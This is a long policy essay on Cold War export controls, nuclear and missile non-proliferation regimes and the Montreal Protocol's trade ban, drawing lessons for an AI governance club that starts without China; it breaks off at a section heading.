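In 1952, while Chinese troops were fighting American and allied forces in Korea, the members set up a separate China Committee and denied China many goods they were willing to sell to the Soviet Union. Diplomats called the gap between the two sets of rules the "China differential". The United States embargoed all its trade with China and held Japan to tighter rules than most allies followed. A circular telegram, *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Acheson, 1952), describes a secret agreement that committed Japan to embargo everything on the international lists and the American security lists, plus further items the two governments would choose together.

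After the Korean armistice of 1953, the allies grew increasingly impatient with the differential. A speaker in the Commons complained in April 1957 that Britain had gone from being China's leading supplier to ranking below Switzerland, which was selling China power stations (Hansard, 1957). The British government also thought it "farcical", in the words of *Trade with China* (1957), a report in New Zealand's *Press*, that goods could go to Russia but not to China, when the Soviet Union could pass them on.

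The members negotiated for three weeks that May. France proposed to end the differential within a year, while the United States offered to free many goods if the others would tighten controls on the rest. The United States eventually accepted a compromise drafted by other delegations, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc (Hansard). He said he expected most of the other members to do the same, and they did.

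The differential made China's imports more expensive but did not stop many of them. In *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), the CIA estimated that ending it would save China about $35 million a year on transport and on the premiums it paid for smuggled goods and for rubber from countries outside the embargo. This extra expense was equivalent to a tax of roughly nine per cent on China's recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. The gain could reach $190 million if the United States also relaxed its own embargo and several other restrictions ended. But the CIA did not expect China to get many goods that it could not already obtain through third countries.

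China also had some leverage. It withheld coal and iron ore from Japan to press the Japanese government to drop the controls. The CIA thought ending this boycott could raise China's earnings from Japan by as much as $50 million a year.

In 1969 the allies introduced another differential, which made 42 items harder to sell to China than to the Soviet Union, in order to hinder Chinese nuclear testing (Gong 2025, *Computers for China*). It began to weaken after President Nixon lifted the American embargo in 1971, as the allies competed to sell to China. They abolished the China Committee in January 1972, and by March 1975 only computers remained of the 42 items. China had not agreed to any limit on its weapons in return. The United States relaxed the embargo because it wanted better relations with China and did not want American firms to miss the new market.

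### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the United States tried to control its allies' trade without their consent. The Soviet Union was building a 5,700-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European manufacturers badly wanted the work. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that equipment orders for this and related Soviet pipelines might total $10–15 billion in the first half of the 1980s, enough to make the difference between a boom and a recession in some industries.

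Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to it. European firms could still supply the pipeline, so on 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. This extraterritorial control had little to do with CoCom's purpose of denying the Soviet armed forces useful technology. Reagan's statement gave the objective as "reconciliation in Poland" (Reagan Library, 1982).

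The European Community lodged a formal objection in August. France went further and ordered the French subsidiary of an American company, Dresser Industries, to ship its compressors, a decision the Heritage Foundation attacked in *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982). In Scotland, John Brown Engineering loaded its equipment onto a Soviet freighter, according to a September newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. In 1971, however, Britain had asked Washington for a special licence before the same firm sold China turbines with General Electric parts. The allies would follow American re-export rules when they could accept Washington's decision, but the pipeline was too valuable to them to give up.

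Washington punished the firms by cutting them off from American goods. The orders hurt companies in four allied countries but did not stop the deliveries. By November the administration was looking for a way to end the sanctions. National Security Council minutes held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show Secretary of State George Shultz presenting an allied package of criteria for East–West trade and subjects for joint study. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them, although conditions in Poland had hardly improved.

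The United States could have expected this from its experience in 1962, when it tried to stop sales of wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It acted through NATO, knowing that Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its firms cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain ignored the NATO directive. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

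### Milling machines for submarines

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved goods that all the members agreed the Soviet Union should not have. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, contracted to sell a Soviet trading organisation four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could move its cutting tool along nine axes at once, so it could shape large ship propellers very smoothly. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

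CoCom prohibited sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese licensing office that its machines had two axes and would help a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad, and nobody checked what was in the crates. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the company later sold four more machines, with five axes each, for $10.7 million, and called them drilling machines.

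CoCom may have learned of the sales only because of a failed blackmail attempt. According to the Japanese account, a trading-company manager in Moscow demanded money in 1985 to keep quiet, and wrote to CoCom after not getting it. Pentagon officials said they had learned of the sales from other clues. The story became public in April 1987, and that summer members of the House of Representatives smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn.

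Estimates of the military damage run from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to show how much harm was done. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. But Soviet designers were also making progress on their own, and a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear Soviet submarines. Even so, this case is the best evidence that CoCom's controls could matter, because Soviet agents went to great trouble to get one kind of machine that the Soviet Union evidently could not make well enough itself.

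The Senate voted in 1987 to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including their parent companies, for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the ban, fearing that allies would retaliate and lose interest in CoCom. American companies also lobbied against it, including Apple, which had no other supplier for one of its printers. Congress passed a milder law in 1988 that included a three-year ban on government purchases from the two subsidiaries responsible, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, according to the notes to the US Code published by Justia.

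By then the allies had taken substantial steps of their own. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg Trading and charged its manager. Wrubel notes that the Norwegian licensing system had only six officials, compared with 488 in the main American office. A strong American office could not make up for weak ones elsewhere, because the Soviet Union needed only one supplier to get past one of them.

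Japan and Norway cooperated with Washington over the milling machines, while France and Britain had defied it over the pipeline. An important difference is that Japan and Norway accepted that the sale was wrong and had broken their own laws. Money also mattered, because Toshiba made about a tenth of its sales in the United States, some $2.3 billion, and its subsidiary had put that at risk for $28 million in Soviet orders.

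### How much of the Soviet lag the embargo explains

Soviet computers were years behind Western ones throughout the embargo, though the gap alone doesn't show that CoCom caused it. The main Soviet line of mainframes copied IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, and its successor. Soviet engineers spent much of the period from 1967 to 1972 taking smuggled machines apart and learning to reproduce them, and by the end of it the original design was eight years old. Some of this delay must be due to the embargo, since they had to work without IBM's help.

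But a great deal of technology got past the embargo. Wrubel cites a press estimate that the Soviet Union illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of advanced equipment and 40,000 technical documents between the late 1970s and 1985. If lack of access had been the main problem, these should have done much to solve it. Thane Gustafson, who studied Soviet technology policy, argued that Soviet industry was poor at combining imported technology with its own production and gained little from buying finished products.

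The civilian economy provides a rough test of how much the embargo held the Soviet Union back, because the West sold it plenty of technology with no military use. Fiat supplied the designs for a car factory in 1966, and the factory was still making versions of the same car when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its managers had little reason to improve the car, since they worked to production quotas and had no serious competitors, but no embargo prevented them from doing so.

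The Office of Technology Assessment asked officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan whether things would be different without CoCom, and the usual answer was "yes, but not much". They said the Soviet Union had few goods to offer in payment and its bureaucracy was exhausting to deal with. One computer executive, whose firm the Soviets had asked to build a computer in Sverdlovsk, said the logistics would deter him even without CoCom. These witnesses wanted to sell more to the East, so they had a motive to play down the embargo, just as American defence officials had a motive to exaggerate what the Soviets gained by evading it.

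The failings of central planning probably explain most of the Soviet Union's general lag in computing, and CoCom probably made a real difference with a few tools that were hard to copy. The general lag is therefore poor evidence that an embargo would hold back China, whose technology companies compete fiercely with one another. But an embargo on EUV lithography machines would resemble the one on nine-axis milling machines, which is the more encouraging part of CoCom's record.

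### The successor that let Russia in

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments wanted Russia as a partner. They closed CoCom in March 1994 and replaced it in 1996 with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Russia joined and which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. The members, now 42, agree on lists of goods to control, but each decides for itself whether to allow a sale, so the United States lost the veto it had often used in CoCom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*, some members of Congress were unhappy from the start because the new body seemed ill suited to coordinating controls against particular countries.

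The members can change the lists only by consensus. This worked tolerably until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Since then, Russia has used its veto to keep new items off the lists, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in 2026. The other members cannot expel Russia, because expulsion would also require consensus and Russia would not agree to it.

The other members have got around the veto by adopting the same controls separately, as national laws. In September 2024 the United States offered licence-free exports of certain emerging technologies to countries whose controls matched its rules. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The scheme, which covers 24 technologies, is a small club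 in the economic sense, because a government that aligns its rules gets easier access to American goods.

Wassenaar is still useful to these countries. Its members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before adopting them at home. But separate national laws are harder to keep aligned than a common list, and a government can change its own law without other countries' agreement. Wolf and Weinstein would prefer a new regime of "techno-democracies" that could decide without Russia.

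China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but the application stalled over members' concerns about China's record on spreading weapons technology, and China gradually lost interest. If it had joined, it could now veto any proposal to add chipmaking equipment to Wassenaar's control list. SIPRI nevertheless suggests that members reconsider the application, in the hope that China would then bring its export controls closer to the common standard.

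Russia's veto is not a reason to exclude rivals from every international body. In a body for reporting AI incidents, a rival that refuses to agree can do little harm, because the other members can keep reporting. But a rival with a veto can do serious harm in a body that must keep updating a technical list, and a list of dangerous AI capabilities would go out of date much faster than a list of machine tools. If China joined an AI regime, the founders would be wise to let a large majority change its technical rules.

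### What carries over to chips

Washington has more power over its allies' chip industries than it had over European pipeline firms, because so much chipmaking equipment contains American technology. CoCom's members believed the Soviet Union could always find another supplier for most goods, but only ASML can supply an EUV machine. That makes leaks easier to prevent at the top of the supply chain, though ordinary chips are harder to control because they are small and many traders handle them. Every government along the route would need enough licensing officers to notice a false description of the goods, which neither Japan nor Norway had in 1981.

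Allies may be less willing to accept the economic harm today, because China has broader leverage than the Soviet Union, whose gas gave it some leverage over Western Europe. China has restricted exports of critical minerals since 2023, and SIPRI describes how it has used such controls to retaliate against American restrictions and to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. China also withheld coal and iron ore in the 1950s, but this did much less harm.

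China also matters far more to the sellers than the communist bloc did. In the early 1980s, according to figures that Wrubel cites, trade with the bloc made up 1.7 per cent of American exports and between two and six per cent of the trade of the larger European countries. Chinese customers provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, which helps explain why the Dutch and American governments disagree over how much more the company should give up. Toshiba stood to lose far more in America than it could earn from the Soviet Union, but a chip-equipment maker told to abandon China could lose a large share of its sales, and its government will want to know who will cover the loss.

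## Nuclear and missile controls while China was outside

Nuclear and missile controls are the closest precedent for an AI safety regime that starts without China, because the governments that set them up mostly wanted to reduce a danger to everyone, whereas CoCom's members wanted to keep the communist countries weak. Four of these controls began without China between 1963 and 1987. China later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It promised to follow the missile regime's guidelines without becoming a member, and it never signed the 1963 test ban.

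### The test ban that China rejected

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests as well, but gave up, partly because they disagreed about how to detect them. Any country could join, and more than 120 did.

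China attacked the treaty before the signing. On 31 July it proposed that every country destroy all its nuclear weapons, starting by closing foreign bases and ending all tests, including underground ones (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*). China would have given up nothing, since it had no nuclear weapons yet. But it had a point, because the treaty let countries with large arsenals keep improving them through underground tests. Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot" (N.Z.P.A.-Reuter, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*).

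The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* quotes an American prediction that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would recruit as many signatories as he could to isolate China. If that was the plan, it did not change China's position. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and in June 1966 the *People's Daily* said that China would not join under any circumstances (N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*). The table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* lists 23 Chinese tests in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980. France also refused to sign and carried out 46 such tests between 1966 and 1974.

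Radioactive fallout nevertheless declined steeply. *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident* (Aoyama, 2018) gives yearly measurements from Tokyo of caesium-137, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions. The table below compares some of them with the number of atmospheric tests.

| Year | Atmospheric tests by the three founders | Atmospheric tests by China and France | Caesium-137 falling on Tokyo (becquerels per square metre) |
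|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 117 | 0 | 811 |
| 1963 | 4 | 0 | 1,930 |
| 1964 | 0 | 1 | 597 |
| 1965 | 0 | 1 | 392 |
| 1967 | 0 | 5 | 81 |
| 1970 | 0 | 9 | 102 |
| 1974 | 0 | 10 | 61 |
| 1977 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The single atmospheric test of 1964 was China's first bomb.

Aoyama's yearly United Nations figures for explosive power add up to about 31 megatons for all atmospheric tests after 1963, out of 440 megatons since 1945. The 1962 tests alone released 170 megatons. Kinase, Adachi and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal variations of 90Sr and 137Cs in atmospheric depositions*, found that tests by the outsiders, China and France, still slowed the decline in fallout, which sped up again after the last test in 1980.

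Fallout would have dropped somewhat without the Partial Test Ban Treaty, because the superpowers had just finished an exceptional burst of testing. But their earlier, informal pause lasted only from November 1958 to September 1961, and the Soviet Union set off 58 explosions in the atmosphere that year. The treaty has held for more than sixty years, and no party withdrew when China tested, although any could have done so on three months' notice.

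The members could tolerate China's refusal to join the test ban because fallout adds up and they had caused nearly all of it. The treaty also did little to limit them militarily. They carried out about 1,200 more tests underground, so China did not gain on them by testing in the open air. Members of an AI slowdown, however, would give up part of their lead while an outsider carried on, and that outsider could do great harm by releasing a single model. The test ban is a better precedent for rules against accidents in members' own laboratories. If those laboratories cause most of the danger, the rules can remove most of it whatever China does.

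China last tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere in October 1980, after 16 years of such tests, and announced in 1986 that it would not resume them. It never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it has followed the treaty's main rule since 1980.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Pakistan's bomb

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), meaning inspections and accounting of nuclear material. Nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty defines as only those countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. China had exploded its first device more than two years before that date, so it could join at any time and keep its weapons.

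In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 1992 only nine had built a nuclear explosive, and one of them, South Africa, had dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sweden and Switzerland had studied building weapons but gave up the idea and joined. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and dropped a secret weapons programme under American pressure. The United States also made Taiwan, also a party to the treaty, abandon work that could have led to a bomb. The last two cases are the most striking because both governments had reason to fear a nuclear-armed China that accepted none of the treaty's limits.

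The treaty was only one reason South Korea and Taiwan did not build nuclear weapons. Both also depended on American protection, which Washington could threaten to reduce. An AI club would need similar influence over its members, and its closest equivalent is probably control over access to chips or the best models.

China's absence did the most damage in Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), China did not oppose the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s and 1970s. From 1981 it exported nuclear materials without requiring IAEA safeguards, mainly to earn foreign currency. According to a CIA estimate described in Pakistan Today's *China provided nuclear weapons designs to Pakistan*, China verbally agreed in 1974 to help Pakistan towards a nuclear explosion and made a more hedged commitment in 1976. In 1983 the State Department concluded that the two countries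 had cooperated on fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) and possibly on weapon design, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

The most detailed account comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) reports his claim that in 1982 China gave Pakistan 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. Khan said China also supplied 15 tons of uranium gas for enrichment and the blueprint of a bomb it had already tested. Khan was a smuggler with a motive to spread the blame, but Libya's nuclear files support part of his account. According to the National Security Archive (2004), a research institute that publishes declassified American records, the files included weapon-design documents from Pakistan, some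 of them containing Chinese-language material. Chinese officials had answered questions from three American administrations with denials and equivocation.

Nuclear technology also leaked from the countries that were trying to stop the spread of the bomb. Khan had acquired centrifuge technology in Europe, and China received it in return for its help. He later sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The treaty had reduced the number of governments that wanted a bomb, but it could not stop one that still wanted it and had a willing supplier outside the treaty.

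China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992 and cut back its nuclear exports considerably during the 1990s. A separate bargain with the United States probably helped. The two countries had signed a civilian nuclear trade agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified China's conduct. China promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities without safeguards, and in October 1997 to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998. American firms could then sell reactors to China, and Westinghouse won a contract for four in 2006.

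The new promises did not immediately end Chinese help to foreign weapons programmes. American intelligence still called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the promise about safeguards. Kan also notes that in February 2004 the head of US military intelligence testified that Chinese organisations remained involved in nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, in some cases without the Chinese government's knowledge.

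### A supplier group that China joined

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975. France helped found the group, although France, like China, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. A supplier regime can therefore include an important seller that rejects the related treaty.

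The group's main instrument is its trigger list, which covers reactors, nuclear fuel and equipment made especially for nuclear work. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. Since 1992 the buyer has normally had to accept full-scope safeguards, which means inspections at all its nuclear facilities, not only the one receiving the goods. Otherwise a country could run imported reactors under inspection and make bombs at a facility that isn't inspected. A second list covers goods with both nuclear and other uses.

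Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new member, a change to the lists or an exemption. The group has no inspectors or court of its own and cannot fine anyone. Each government licenses its own exporters, and if a government ignores the guidelines, the others can only complain or impose their own sanctions.

For years China was the only major nuclear supplier outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It applied in January 2004, and the Bush administration supported it after a heated internal debate between officials who doubted China's commitment and others who thought membership would encourage cooperation. On 5 May, while the application was pending, China signed a contract to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, which did not accept full-scope safeguards. The group exempts contracts signed before a country joins. At a congressional hearing that month, Assistant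 Secretary of State John Wolf conceded that the administration had not seen the contract. The group admitted China on 28 May.

China later agreed to build a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma. In 2010 an American official said that China would need an exemption for them, and the Obama administration decided to vote against one. China said the reactors were based on a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, made before China joined, and went ahead. Both reactors were running by 2017, and work on a fifth began in 2023. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States considers only the first two reactors consistent with China's commitments.

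The Chashma reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they are much less dangerous than the uranium and blueprint of 1982. The United States had also weakened its own case in 2008 by persuading the group to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, had nuclear weapons and no full-scope safeguards. When India applied to join in 2016, China opposed it, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the group works by consensus, China's opposition was enough to keep India out.

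Before China's admission, Wolf had argued that membership would add other countries' influence to American pressure, while sceptics in Congress feared that China would obstruct the group and that the United States would lose leverage. The sceptics have proved closer to right. Once China joined in 2004, the members could no longer offer it admission in return for better conduct. They had nothing comparable to offer instead, and China could block their decisions. An AI club would be wise to settle any pending sales or model releases, and examine the contracts, before it admits a new member.

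### Missile guidelines that China follows from outside

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an understanding among the seven largest Western economies and now has 35 members. It is not a treaty. Under its guidelines, members should almost always refuse to export Category I goods, which include complete missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They judge Category II goods, mostly components and technology, case by case. In 1993 they extended the presumption of refusal to any missile that a buyer intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

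A missile can usually fly further with a lighter load, so the guidelines apply to the range it could reach, not only the range the seller advertises. This mattered for the Chinese M-11, a short-range missile with an advertised range just under 300 kilometres and a payload well over 500 kilograms. Kan records that the United States spent most of the 1990s trying to stop China from supplying M-11s to Pakistan, using sanctions that it lifted in return for promises.

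| China's promise | What the United States did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 and February 1992: tentatively agreed to follow the guidelines | Waived its sanctions of June 1991 | China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| October 1994: repeated the promise in a joint statement | Waived its sanctions of August 1993 | American intelligence called China the most significant supplier of goods for weapons of mass destruction in late 1996 |
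| November 2000: promised not to help any country build nuclear-capable missiles | Waived sanctions over the M-11s and agreed to process satellite licences again | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in early 2001 |
| August 2002: published export regulations and a control list | Kept the sanctions it had imposed in September 2001 | The United States punished NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, in 2003 over missile technology for Iran |

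The Clinton administration did not officially determine until 2000, eight years after the delivery, that China had transferred complete missiles. It had an incentive to delay, since a finding would have required sanctions. China also linked missiles to American arms sales to Taiwan. It left talks on Middle Eastern arms control after President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan in September 1992. The M-11 delivery came two months later, although Kan thinks China had probably planned it already.

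American sanctions could hurt because US law extended the penalties for one company's conduct to a wide range of Chinese government activity. When the United States sanctioned a metallurgical company in 2001, the Chinese space industry lost access to American satellites. This breadth also made severe penalties awkward to use. The sanctions on NORINCO could have blocked an estimated $12 billion of imports from other Chinese firms, so the administration waived the import ban for those firms for a year, extended the waiver repeatedly and made it permanent in 2007.

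By 2006 several of the sanctioned companies were seeking American training in export controls, which Kan takes as evidence that sanctions worked, though about half of the sanctioned companies had offended more than once. NORINCO's president signed a non-proliferation statement in 2008, but in 2011 the company was one of three that tried to sell $200 million of arms to Libya despite a United Nations embargo.

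China applied to join the missile regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. Opponents had argued that membership would exempt China from some American sanctions, give it access to shared intelligence and let it obstruct decisions. Supporters replied that China would be more cooperative if it helped write the rules. According to Congressional Research Service reporting from May 2026, China is still not a member but has agreed to follow the regime's guidelines.

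### Following the rules without joining

Adherence without membership suits the members because China takes on some of their obligations without gaining a veto or access to their intelligence, and the members can still punish its companies. It also lets China avoid a formal commitment to a body that other countries control.

A country that adheres to the missile guidelines without being a member decides for itself what it has agreed to. A US Senate committee reported in 2000 that China had accepted the guidelines but not the annex, which lists the goods they cover. China's 2002 regulations included a list modelled on the annex but left out the strong presumption against selling Category I missiles. The members had no procedure for making China explain the difference.

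Enforcement has been the larger problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, official US sources indicate that the Chinese government is no longer directly involved in transferring nuclear goods and complete missile systems, but Chinese firms and individuals still supply useful equipment, especially to Iran and North Korea. The United States raised several missile cases with Beijing in 2022, and most were still unresolved the following year. In April 2026, the State Department called entities in China the primary source of a range of equipment for Iran's ballistic missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had put too little effort into stopping such trade for 20 years, and that "over time it becomes a choice".

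What China stood to lose seems to have mattered more than whether it was a full member, and its record does not show that full membership would have worked much better. China is a member of the nuclear trade regime, but its government still builds reactors in Pakistan that the United States says the rules forbid. Its government has stopped selling complete missile systems, even though China is only an adherent to the missile regime. The comparison is rough, because the reactors are large civilian projects for a close ally, while missile sales put China's satellite business at risk.

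For AI, adherence might mean that China writes a club's safety tests into its own law. This would help set standards, because most large companies would probably comply most of the time. It would protect less well against open-weight release, where one careless company could do lasting damage. Members would want China at least to publish a list of the models and dangers the law covers, and to name an office to answer questions about suspected breaches.

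### Uranium, chips and model weights

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them compare advanced chips to fissile material because both have civilian and military uses and come from a few expensive facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that both are quantifiable, so an inspector can in principle compare what a country has declared with what it holds.

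Inspectors have better tools for uranium than for AI chips, however. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA's authority rests on physical checks: its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect traces of fissile material. Chips give off no radiation, and one chip may be training a dangerous model while an identical one recommends films. Baker, in a study included in Hatz's review, nevertheless argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear arms control if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods in advance.

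The nuclear analogy fails most clearly for a trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Someone who understands the science of bombs still needs fissile material, while someone with the weights and moderate expertise can skip the enormous computation used in training.

Pakistan got the bomb design from China, and Khan's network passed it on to Libya, but Libya never built a bomb because it did not have enough enriched uranium. The 50 kilograms of enriched uranium that China reportedly gave Pakistan was enough for two bombs, and Pakistan had to enrich its own for any more. If China had released a dangerous AI model instead, Pakistan could have kept it and given Libya a perfect copy. Libya would have needed some chips to run the model, but far fewer than China had used to train it.

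AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further and rejects the comparison with chips too. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. The article argues that smugglers already get advanced chips into China and that Chinese firms may eventually make their own. It also points out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with performance, so an outsider with slightly worse models can still do most of what the leaders can.

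The nuclear cartel was leaky, since natural uranium is fairly common and the technology for enrichment, the difficult step, spread from Europe to Pakistan and then to China. The controls still made the bomb slower and more expensive to build, and they gave governments time to talk other countries out of wanting one. Chip controls could help in the same way even if they leak. A stronger objection to the comparison is that AI becomes useful gradually, so an outsider delayed by a year may still have models good enough for most harmful purposes.

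Secrecy has also delayed rivals less than governments hoped. Ord, also cited in Hatz's review, examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak to rivals even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Those in the lead would have very little time for safety research if they put it off until just before they built powerful AI.

Governments had decades to deal with a country outside their nuclear controls. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years after it came into force, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group almost 29 years after its first meeting. Pakistan had European centrifuge technology and Chinese help by the early 1980s, but it did not test a bomb until May 1998. An AI regime whose members are only months ahead of China would have to obtain its cooperation much faster, or be ready to defend against the models Chinese developers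 release in the meantime.

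## The ozone treaty's trade ban on non-members

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred members from trading in those chemicals with non-members and later paid poorer countries to comply. China joined less than four years after other governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, whereas it took 22 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every country now belongs to the protocol, so it is the best evidence that a treaty can start without some of the countries it most needs and still end up with all of them.

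The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, and less ozone would mean more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European governments resisted controls for years, partly to protect their manufacturers. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how the discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica changed the politics. At Montreal, rich countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Developing countries could increase theirs for ten years before they had to cut.

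China and India at first stayed out of the treaty, objecting that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The members could not ignore them for long. American officials forecast that 50 per cent of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if the United States alone cut its emissions, because developing countries would use more CFCs. Under the treaty, they forecast a loss of 1.2 per cent.

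### What Article 4 prohibits

The trade ban is in *Article 4* of the treaty, which the United Nations Environment Programme publishes in its original and amended forms. The 1987 text required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members by January 1990, one year after the treaty took effect. Members would also list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing those from non-members. From 1993, developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members, and the amended text extends this rule to all members. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making CFCs to non-members.

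A non-member could escape the ban without joining. If it supplied data and a meeting of the members found that it fully obeyed the treaty's limits, members could trade with it as usual. The amended text also treats a country as a non-member only for the chemicals whose limits it has not accepted. A country that accepted the limits on CFCs but rejected those on a newer chemical would therefore lose trade only in the newer chemical.

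The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts judged this impracticable and the members never adopted it. The AI certification plan of Trager and colleagues would ban goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, which is the same approach as the one part of the ozone ban that governments abandoned.

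Article 4 also protected the members, since without it a CFC manufacturer could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold its products back to them. Barrett argues that the threat of a trade ban was therefore credible, because members would gain by carrying it out, and says that they never had to do so.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small

Barrett thinks that an environmental treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, and that without penalties, improving one of these usually weakens another. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is an example. The United States refused to ratify it, Canada ratified it and then far exceeded its limit, and China and India joined only because it required no cuts from them.

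A simple calculation shows why countries leave. Suppose that each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and that cutting *q* units costs the country *q*²/2. A country that considers only itself will cut one unit. Countries in a group of *m* also consider the benefit to one another, so each cuts *m* units. In a group of four, they cut 16 units in total at a cost of 8 each, so each has a net gain of 8. If one leaves, it cuts one unit and the other three cut three each. The leaver then gets the benefit of ten units at a cost of 0.5, so its net gain rises from 8 to 9.5.

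In a group of two, each country gains 2 by staying and 1.5 by leaving, so the group holds together. In a group of three, countries gain equally from staying or leaving, and in any larger group they gain more by leaving. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds the same limit of two or three members among identical countries, however many countries exist, and calls it the "small coalition paradox".

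A trade ban can overcome the paradox because outsiders lose more trade as more countries join the treaty. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) describe a tipping point in membership, above which every remaining outsider does better by joining.

### One country's decision

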